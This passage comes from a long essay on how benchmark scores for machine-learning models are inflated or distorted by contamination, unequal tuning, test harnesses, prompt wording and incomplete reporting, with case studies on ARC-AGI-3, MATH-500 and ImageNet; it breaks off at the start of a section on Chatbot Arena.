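Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that test questions, or material very close to them, were in the training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that this makes results for the Qwen2.5 models unreliable on several popular tests. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

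Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) acknowledges that the Qwen2.5-Math models may have seen similar problems, but its researchers believe their own experimental data did not overlap with the models' training data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and this pattern appeared in OLMo, Qwen and Llama models. The prompt may bring out a useful way of working, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

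Under all of these explanations, the trained model does score higher on MATH-500, but it would be a mistake to credit the reward and expect the same training to work on another model. A developer who tried the method only on Qwen would have had no way to notice that mistake.

### New questions for old image tests

People worried about reused tests before language models existed. Thousands of researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures for years, so the classifiers might have become good at those particular pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to collect new test images and ran a wide range of existing classifiers on them.

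On new test images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10. But the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, so the gains carried over in full. If researchers had been fitting their classifiers to the old images, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, but they lost less than the older ones.

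Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they chose images whose labels people agreed on most readily, the drop disappeared. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that noise in measuring this agreement had made the new test harder than intended. Correcting for it left only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained, so most of the apparent failure to generalize came from a difference between the two tests.

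Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Contestants can submit many entries and see a public score for each, but Kaggle bases the final ranking on a second set of data that it uses only once. If repeated submissions led to much overfitting, final scores would fall well below public ones. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of this.

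These two studies are good evidence that test reuse alone often does limited harm. They fit the theory that large tests and similar candidates reduce the winner's curse. But Kaggle's two sets usually come from the same source, so the contests show little about performance on a different kind of data. Also, developers in both studies learned about the test mainly through scores. A language model can learn the questions and answers themselves if they are in its training text, and this can raise its score far more.

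### New questions for language models

To avoid contamination, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, built ArxivRollBench from newly published scientific papers. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps or choose the passage that comes next. Liang and colleagues plan to replace the questions every six months and publish the old ones. For a public test and a new test in the same field, with scores $p$ and $q$, their measure of overestimation is

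$$\frac{2(p-q)}{p+q}.$$

A model that scores 80% on the public test and 30% on the new one gets 0.91. The full measure averages this over several fields and adds a similar term for tests that have no paired test. Liang and colleagues report the highest values, some above 1, for the Qwen models and for Microsoft's Phi models.

These values do not show how much contamination raised the models' public scores. Answering a school maths question and ordering sentences from a physics paper are different skills, so a model that had never seen the test questions could also score 80% on one and 30% on the other. The answer format also seems to have lowered some scores. Guessing among the four possible orders would give about 25%, yet on the computer science papers Phi-3-mini scored 6% and Qwen3-14B scored 5%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 31%. Liang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens,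 so some models may have run out of tokens or replied in the wrong form.

The rankings are more useful, correlating at 0.61 to 0.76 with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. As with ImageNet, new questions are better for ranking models than for measuring how much their old scores were inflated.

Contamination can also affect a benchmark whose test questions are secret. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids, which models receive as grids of digits. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, their prompt did not mention ARC or say which digit stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material.

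This does not show that the secret puzzles leaked, because the model could have learned the code from the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* explains why the public puzzles may be enough. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the correct reasoning and repeat. After millions of puzzles, little in the secret set would be new to the model, because it closely resembles the public set. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot precisely measure the effect on scores, so we do not know what share of the scores would remain without it.

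There is none either for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises a model's score and faulty tests lower it, so a reader cannot be sure which way to correct an old score.

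Kelly and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Under stricter scoring, which required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the five averaged 86%. Their failure rate therefore rose from about 3% to 14%.

This drop can occur without memorization. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each version of a question correctly would get all five right 86% of the time. The result is more relevant to reliability. Someone who gives a model a long series of easy tasks needs the stricter figure, but the first may be enough for someone who can check each answer.

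### Surviving shares compared

The table lists the cases where the evidence allows a rough share. For the optimizers, it counts extra speed over AdamW.

| Gain | First measurement | Stricter measurement | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, small models | 100% faster | 30% faster after equal tuning | 30% |
| Muon, about 1 billion parameters | 100% faster | 10% to 40% faster, depending on the study | 10–40% |
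| Soap, small models | 40% faster | 30% faster after equal tuning | 75% |
| Weakening weight decay in Muon | 0.024–0.035 bits per byte | 0.004–0.005 after equal tuning | 10–21% |
| Open-RS on AIME'24 | 10–15% | 1.3 points on average, with more seeds | About 10%, possibly zero |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 points on AIME'24 | 8.0 points on AIME'25 | 96% |
| LIMR | 10.0 points on AIME'24 | −0.9 points on AIME'25 | None |
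| Correct rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.1 points over no training | 7.7 points over random rewards | 26% |
| Better ImageNet classifiers | 1 point on the old images | 1.1 points on new images | About 110% |

We should not average these shares, because the retests removed different things. Equal tuning removes the part of a gain that came from tuning the baseline poorly, so the share depends heavily on how badly the baseline was tuned. Soap's developers had already done most of the baseline tuning, so equal tuning could remove little of its gain. New seeds remove luck, which matters a lot with 30 questions and much less with thousands. New questions remove the advantage of having seen the old ones, which was large for some language models and apparently small for image classifiers.

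A low share also doesn't always mean a small improvement. If the original comparison was bad enough, a modest real gain can be a tiny share of the reported one, as with the change to Muon's weight decay. A method that keeps 6 points of a reported 20-point gain has a lower share than one that keeps 1 point of 2, but it is more useful.

Researchers probably ran many of these retests because they already doubted the claims. Wen and colleagues wanted to know why most companies still used AdamW when so many other optimizers were reportedly up to twice as fast. Hochlehnert and colleagues were responding to inconsistent claims about reasoning, and Xin to comparisons that reused one setting for both methods. Claims that researchers doubt are likely to have weaker baselines or larger reported gains than most, so the share of the gain that survives a retest is probably lower than average. A retest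 that overturns a claim is also more interesting to publish than one that confirms it.

The broader studies fit this pattern. Recht and colleagues tested many kinds of classifiers, and Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred contests. Both found little overfitting to reused tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues covered many of the small open reasoning models of the time and found that the share of a model's gain that remained on new questions ranged from none to all. The difference may also reflect the type of test, since none of the broader studies checked whether developers had tuned their baselines fairly.

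Selection may also work in the other direction. Outsiders need the method and enough computing power to repeat a comparison with equal tuning, and they often need the model's weights or training data to check for contamination. They can train very small models from scratch on a single graphics chip, as Xin did, but they cannot retrain a leading company's largest model with a better-tuned baseline. How much of those companies' claims about their training methods would survive a retest is mostly unknown.

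## Harness experiments: the same language model under different test setups

Few outsiders can retrain a leading company's language model, but many can run it in a different harness and see how its score changes. In 2026, researchers often did this with ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored from 13% to 98% on the same 25 games, depending on the harness.

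### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. On each turn the player can press a key, undo the last move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures, so the games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

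The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, which requires sending those games to the companies' servers. It reserves the other 55 for a competition. The designers made the private games unlike the public ones because models appeared to have learned the format of the earlier ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from public examples.

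An agent's score on a level it completes is

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent's actions}}\right)^2$$

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. If a person needs 10 moves and the agent takes 100, the agent earns 1%. Levels it doesn't finish earn nothing, and later levels count for more. The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level. The foundation originally used the second-best player but found, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, that this made luck too important, because one early choice could put the best possible result out of reach.

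Squaring makes the score very sensitive to wasted moves. An agent that finishes every level in 1.5 times as many moves as a person scores 44%, and one that takes twice as many scores 25%. A harness that helps the agent avoid repeating its mistakes can therefore raise the score a lot without helping it finish any more levels.

Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. On that basis, it says that people can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games.

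### A harness built on three games

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. One, task-specific overfitting, happens when people who know the public games build or train an agent and then test it on those same games. The foundation released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions, to show how little a high public score can mean.

Domain-specific overfitting means building an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on many similar games or writing suitable strategies into its harness. This can also raise the score on private games, so keeping games private is not enough to prevent it. In Whiteson and colleagues' terms, such an agent fits its target if its developers claim only that it plays ARC-AGI-3. The foundation calls it overfitting because it wants the score to measure general intelligence.

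Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games. It then tested those harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. With this harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87 but stayed at 0% on another, BP35.

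The foundation concluded that the model could read the grid and reply in the required format, because it nearly solved the TR87 variant through the same interface. This seems right. The foundation also concluded that a specially built harness does not carry over from games its developers have seen to games they haven't. The example is weak evidence for this, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers started with, so the 97.1% looks like a case where the harness did carry over.

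ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, lists a coding agent by the same Duke researchers at 50.2% on the public games. Even if that agent scored 100% on the three original games, it would still have averaged about 43% on the other 22. This is only a rough check, because the researchers may have changed the harness or the model since the experiment. The score suggests that a harness built on three games can help with many others, though unreliably.

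### Two settings that tripled a score

At first, ARC Prize treated low scores mainly as evidence about the models. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. In one common failure, a model correctly noticed what an action did but misunderstood how the game worked.

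In July 2026, OpenAI staff investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's results found another cause of low scores: the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages.

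OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. One retained the model's reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, summarized old context instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The model had not changed, so the official harness had understated its ability. OpenAI did not report how much each setting contributed. Its staff had a reason to look for the problem because the low score puzzled them. Companies have less reason to look for faults that raise their scores, so corrections of this kind will tend to push scores up. But OpenAI was already using both settings in its products, which limits how closely it could have tailored them to these games.

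The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% against the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but these scores are not comparable. The 38.3% comes from the public games with OpenAI's settings. The 30.2%, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), is a verified score from the official harness, which the foundation uses with the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%. Comparing the two official scores may have been unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's critics and supporters disagreed over whether the foundation had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

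Chollet responded by ruling out any harness built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to every customer. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if the settings and the cost were clear.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

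The foundation now uses two harnesses and labels the results separately. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, as its developer intended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for OpenAI's next major model, all on the semi-private games:

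| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

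A researcher's conclusion about reasoning effort would depend on which harness they used. Between low and max effort, the score more than triples with the Standard harness but hardly changes with the Provider Adapter, where scores close to 100% leave little room for improvement. Extra reasoning may partly make up for lost memory, because a model that loses its plan has to work it out again. The foundation runs each test once, so small differences could be chance. It does not explain why Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

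In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that news reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. This criticism is correct, but the headline goes too far. Astra scores 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when both use the Standard harness, and switching Astra to the Provider Adapter adds another 37 points. We can't say how much of the gap between the models would remain if both used the Provider Adapter, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with similar settings comes from the public games.

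The two harnesses also differ in how much further improvement they can measure. Astra reached 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher, while its best score with the Standard harness leaves 37 points to gain. A harness that makes a test harder can be useful for comparing models, even if it understates what they can do.

### Near-perfect scores on the public games

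Other developers reached similar scores with older models by building more elaborate harnesses. One such harness, Schema, has the model write a program that predicts how a game will respond, check it against past moves and use it to plan. Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its announcement, which Hacker News user westurner quoted.

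Both scores depend on a rule for second attempts. For the 99% result, Opus 4.8 played every game first. Fable 5 then played any game on which Opus scored below 80%, and the developers kept the higher of the two scores. For the other result, GPT-5.6 Sol retried its weak games at a higher reasoning effort.

This rule can make a large difference. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of a perfect score on each game and otherwise scores zero. With one attempt per game, it would average 80%. If it retries each failure once and the developer keeps the better result, the same model would average 96%. A user who can recognize failure and start again would benefit in the same way. But ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure how efficiently an agent learns a new game, and the moves in a discarded attempt do not count against the score.

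The simulator mainly helps the model plan. The model must still discover the game's rules before it can write the simulator, and every move it spends on this lowers its score, so the objection that a simulator removes the need to reason about the game is weaker. The simulator does make comparison with people harder, because the human testers could not write programs.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with an open-source toolkit for building agents. The agent had files, a search tool and a command line, and wrote 734 scripts across 25 games, the same number of games as in the public set. Strands Agents compares this score with Opus 5's official 30.16%. The harness probably accounts for much of the difference, but the two scores also appear to come from different sets of games.

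Strands Agents describes the harness as the same minimal one that developers use in their products. The toolkit is general, but the published code adds parts for this benchmark that turn the game board into text, save each board to a log and ask for moves in the game's format. The code also builds on PRO-LONG, a harness whose developers worked with the foundation to test ARC-AGI-3 early on. The result is good evidence that Opus 5 can solve these games with the right software, but weaker evidence that the toolkit would do as well on a task for which nobody had written such parts.

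There is no reliable way to convert these public scores into private ones. The foundation's paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult. Consistent with that, Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. But in its current testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public set as harder and expects semi-private scores to be higher. The relationship between public and private scores may depend on the model and harness.

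Memory and code tools do not guarantee a high score. In May 2026, the foundation adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent harness, to play ARC-AGI-3 with these tools, and it scored 5.2% on the public games at a cost of $2,912. In July, a harness called Retrodict, which made the model test each proposed rule against the recorded history before making more moves, scored 99.9% on the same games for $654. The two entries may also have used different models, so we cannot credit the whole gap to the harness.

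### One agent on three benchmarks

Researchers can test whether a harness is general by running it unchanged on other tasks. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) did this with an agent based on Codex, using the same code, tools and prompts on ARC-AGI-3's public games, a set of mazes called AGI Maze, and Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks. Each benchmark supplied its own task description.

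Rodionov then changed one instruction. The original told the agent to continue until it had finished. The new version told it to continue while it was confident, and to stop and report any problem or uncertainty. No person read the reports, and a script responded only by reminding the agent of its goal and telling it to carry on.

This change of a few words raised ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points, depending on the model and reasoning effort. Rodionov had developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3, so the mazes are a better test of whether it generalizes. Maze scores rose in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.23 points, and fell by 0.20 points in the other. On Terminal-Bench, the changes ranged from −1.50 to +2.25 points, with no clear direction.

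Rodionov also tested an agent specialized for ARC-AGI-3. It kept its records by level and attempt, had to maintain a written account of how the game worked, and left restarts to a script. To isolate one of these differences, Rodionov added only the scripted restarts to the general agent with the new instruction. The mean scores on the public games were:

| Model and effort | General agent | With new instruction | With scripted restarts too | Specialized agent |
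|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The restarts recovered between 34% and 60% of the gap between the general agent with the new instruction and the specialized one. The agent already had the rule that it should restart after losing and only then. The script added no information about the game, but it followed the rule reliably.

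As models improve, the specialized harness adds fewer points to the score but removes a larger share of the remaining failures. The specialized agent's lead over the original general agent shrinks from 25.6 points in the first row to 8.3 in the last, but the general agent also has fewer points left to gain. Specialization recovers 35% of the points the general agent misses with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and 79% with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort.

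In every row, each improvement in score came with a higher computing cost. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, adding scripted restarts roughly tripled the cost. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model doing more work rather than using information better, and Rodionov's experiments cannot separate the two.

When the agent first practiced on seven tutorial mazes, its score on the target maze fell with GPT-5.5 at both effort levels. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the practice helped at extra high effort and had mixed effects at maximum effort.

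A harness does not have to be specific to a benchmark to make a very large difference. On the public games at maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, 89.6% in Rodionov's general agent and 97.9% in the specialized one. Moving from the official harness to the general agent produced about 90% of the total gain. The comparison is rough, because Rodionov's agents could write code, saw images of the board and had a different limit on moves. The general agent was also a simplified version of one built for ARC-AGI-3, so it may have inherited choices that suit these games.

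In an earlier study, Exgentic, Bandel and colleagues tested five agent designs with five language models on six benchmarks, without customizing the agents for each benchmark. According to Rodionov's summary, the choice among closed-source models explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of agent design, although the design still mattered for a given model.

This is compatible with the large changes on ARC-AGI-3, because the share of variation attributed to the model depends on which models and harnesses a study includes. If all five agent designs let a model remember its reasoning, the study cannot show how much worse a model performs without that memory. Comparing five models of nearly equal ability would make the agent design look more important.

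### Labels, wording and typos

The test setup can affect a model's score even on multiple-choice questions. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested 12 open-weight models on 3,679 questions in 26 configurations, which varied the order of the options, the wording and labels in the prompt, and the method of reading the answer. The study either took the answer from the text the model wrote or calculated which option the model was most likely to produce.

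The model gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89% on identical questions, depending on the test setup. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so one ordinary-looking configuration made a capable model seem only slightly better than guessing. The study does not separate wrong answers from answers the software failed to read, so some of the lost points may have little to do with the model's knowledge.

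Four models ranked first in at least one configuration. That count overstates how much the winner varied, because two of the models won only once each, by one and three questions. Both wins came when the software scored the likelihood of each option. A reader who rejects that method for chat models would exclude those two configurations, leaving gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b as the only winners. Even then, changing the option labels from letters to digits switched the winner in all six orderings of the options.

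Parupudi also found that 85% of the answers a model got right in the main configuration became wrong in at least one other. This figure doesn't show how often a typical change reverses an answer, because small error rates add up across configurations, as they do across the repeated questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. A model with an independent 99% chance of success in each configuration would still fail at least once in 26 tries about 23% of the time.

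In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the questions in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding typos, extra spaces or irrelevant characters, or rephrasing the text. Average performance fell by as much as 21%. A single type of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, though this includes cases where only two models with similar scores swapped places.

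They also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $D$ be the question. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y)=\text{Var}_D\big(E[Y\mid D]\big)+E_D\big[\text{Var}(Y\mid D)\big].$$

The first term is the variation between easy and hard questions, and the second is the variation between different wordings of the same question. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly in every wording, and each of the rest correctly in only half of its wordings. Its accuracy is 75%, and wording accounts for two thirds of the total variance. For the models Romanou and colleagues tested, wording accounted for up to half. This is an upper estimate, because they ran each test once and could not separate the effect of wording from randomness in the model's output.

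Newer and larger models also lost performance. The researchers took the most harmful change in each of four categories and averaged the drops, which came to 2.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.1% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 11.5% for the small Llama 3.1 model. These drops are much smaller than the changes on ARC-AGI-3. That may be because an agent there takes hundreds of steps, so losing its memory or misunderstanding an instruction can affect everything it does afterwards.

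### Which score measures the model?

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it treats all models alike and that a future system with general intelligence should succeed in it. Treating models alike is useful for comparing them, but the same software does not necessarily give every model the same opportunity. OpenAI trained its models to keep their earlier reasoning in view. Removing that reasoning puts them in a situation they were not trained for, and could hurt them more than it would hurt a model trained to write detailed notes.

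The foundation also says that it wants to test people and AI systems under the same conditions. By that standard, letting the model keep its reasoning between moves makes the comparison fairer, because human testers could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. Letting the model run code makes it less fair because, as the foundation points out in its discussion of PRO-LONG, the testers had no such tool.

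OpenAI argues that tests should match the way people actually use its models. This is better for customers, who get the model and its memory system together. But for researchers comparing two companies' networks, it mixes the effects of the networks with those of the software each company has built around them. ARC Prize publishes both scores, which serves both groups as long as others don't compare one company's higher score with another's lower one.

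Success and failure in a harness do not provide equal evidence about generality. A model that fails in one harness may still have the ability, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results show. If it succeeds in a specially built harness, the model and harness together can do the task, but the developers may have done part of the work. Whether that success supports a generality claim depends on whether the model can use the same harness for other tasks. Retained reasoning and compaction meet this condition, since OpenAI already uses them for conversation and programming. A strategy written for ARC-AGI-3 does not meet it and is a form of per-environment tuning, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

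Chollet's rule makes nearly the same distinction, but a company could satisfy it and still tune for ARC-AGI-3. It might spend months adjusting a general memory feature on similar games, then offer the feature to every customer. Rodionov's approach of running the same agent on other benchmarks is harder to get around, because a feature tuned to ARC-AGI-3 would probably help less on them.

What counts as part of the model can also change over time. The foundation expects companies to build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their own products. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. The official tests supply no tools, but they cannot detect tools that a company runs on its own servers. If a company put a program for searching the history of moves behind its interface, the program's effect would be included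 in the model's official score.

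## Surveys and audits: what papers and leaderboards leave unreported

Settings, tasks and harnesses can all change a score, so it matters how often developers report them. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech and colleagues (2024) sort the ways of getting a misleading score into contamination, cherry-picking and misreporting, but do not estimate how common any of them is. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers from fields including computer vision and reinforcement learning, and found surprisingly similar complaints in them. Measuring how often researchers leave a choice unreported requires asking them what they did or checking what they published.

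### What conference authors did

Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) surveyed authors at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, two leading machine-learning conferences. According to *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 88% of the ICLR papers tuned their hyperparameters. Only 7% and 6% used anything more sophisticated than manual tuning, a grid of values or random search.

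Varoquaux's *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* reports that researchers usually tuned three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 training runs, and almost half tuned by hand. A grid of 50 runs over four hyperparameters can test fewer than three values of each. Papers typically reported four results per model on each task.

These answers give a rough estimate of how many configurations researchers try, which papers seldom report. If all 50 configurations were equally good, the best score would be too high by about 2.25 times the noise in a single score. Most of the researchers also tuned their baselines, which is some evidence that researchers don't tune only their own method. Varoquaux does not say in the summary whether the baselines got as many runs as the researchers' own methods.

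A search of this size may find good settings and still rank the algorithms wrongly. In the continuous-control experiments by Omi and colleagues, the algorithms' scores levelled off before their ranking settled. On the Atari recordings, the ranking came close to its final order within the first 10 to 25 trials.

The survey has weaknesses. Only 36% of the NeurIPS authors and 49% of the ICLR authors replied, and researchers who tuned carelessly may have been less willing to answer. People who tune by hand may also lose count of what they tried. The survey didn't measure how much of their tuning researchers reported in their papers.

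### Code and checklists at NeurIPS

NeurIPS tried to improve reporting in 2019 with a code policy, a checklist for authors and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, compare code sharing with two other conferences:

| Conference | Policy on code | Final papers with code |
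|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Optional | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected, but not required, for new algorithms | 74.4% |

The whole increase cannot be credited to the checklist. ICML reached 67% a year before it adopted a version of the checklist, so the code policies or a general trend towards sharing probably caused most of the increase. NeurIPS had also tried an early checklist on the final versions of its 2018 papers, so the "before" figure may already include some of a checklist's effect.

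On the checklist, authors marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions, although only 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject. Some answers may also have been wrong. Authors reported supplying code with about 40% of submissions, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those. Some reviewers may have missed the code.

About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers' quality. Shared code would have helped readers find the unmentioned details in PPO, but it usually doesn't show how many configurations the researchers tried and abandoned.

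### Settings missing from published results

A paper can report its trial budget without showing how much that budget affects the results. *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (2026) audits 40 papers on methods that use the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Of these, 30% fully reported the number of trials relative to the number of options, and another 68% reported it in part. But none of the 40 papers varied this ratio, so readers could not tell whether a different budget would have favoured a different method.

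For language-model agents, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, were trying to explain a discrepancy of about ten points between two SWE-bench Verified scores for what was nominally the same model. The two reports had used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, they still could not decide which score to cite. They then scored 12 papers that introduced benchmarks, giving 1 for full disclosure of an item, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none:

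| Item | Agent benchmarks (8 papers) | Static benchmarks (4 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |

No agent paper fully disclosed its harness, partly because the standard was strict. A paper had to give a digital fingerprint of the exact software environment, because a named version can change later. The paper on AgentBench, a set of eight environments, scored zero on cost because it gave the approximate number of calls to the model but no token counts or prices. One person did all the scoring, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that a second auditor could reasonably change several of the scores. They found no false statements, and every zero was for missing information.

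In a much larger audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models into one database and checked whether each entry had the minimum information needed to rerun the test. The required items were the temperature (the randomness setting) and maximum answer length, plus the harness, plan and limits for agents. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For agent benchmarks, the plan and limits were always missing.

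Reuel and colleagues also found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so outsiders can rarely compare two reports. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those gaps could be noise, because the audit used the same threshold for small and large tests.

### What laboratories disclose

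AI companies usually publish a model card or system card with a new model, describing its tests and known risks. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original model-card template does not tell developers to link each reported capability to the benchmark, prompts and scoring settings behind it. A company can therefore follow the template and still leave out the harness, the number of attempts and the reasoning effort. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness alone changed GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort.

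The audit by Reuel and colleagues compared developers with independent testers on 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the independent testers' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. I doubt that the true figure for developers is zero, because the database takes its results from testing software, leaderboards and volunteers, and could easily have missed a setting that a company gave in a footnote or an appendix. The comparison is better evidence that these settings are hard to find than that companies never publish them.

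When a company does not publish a number, such as the computing power used to train a model, outsiders may overestimate it. Anyone who relied on that estimate would give too much credit to computing power and too little to the company's methods. This would make the company look less efficient than it was, so we should not assume that companies withhold only unflattering numbers.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

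Chatbot Arena shows a user answers from two anonymous models and asks which is better. Its operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a lead of $d$ points should win a fraction

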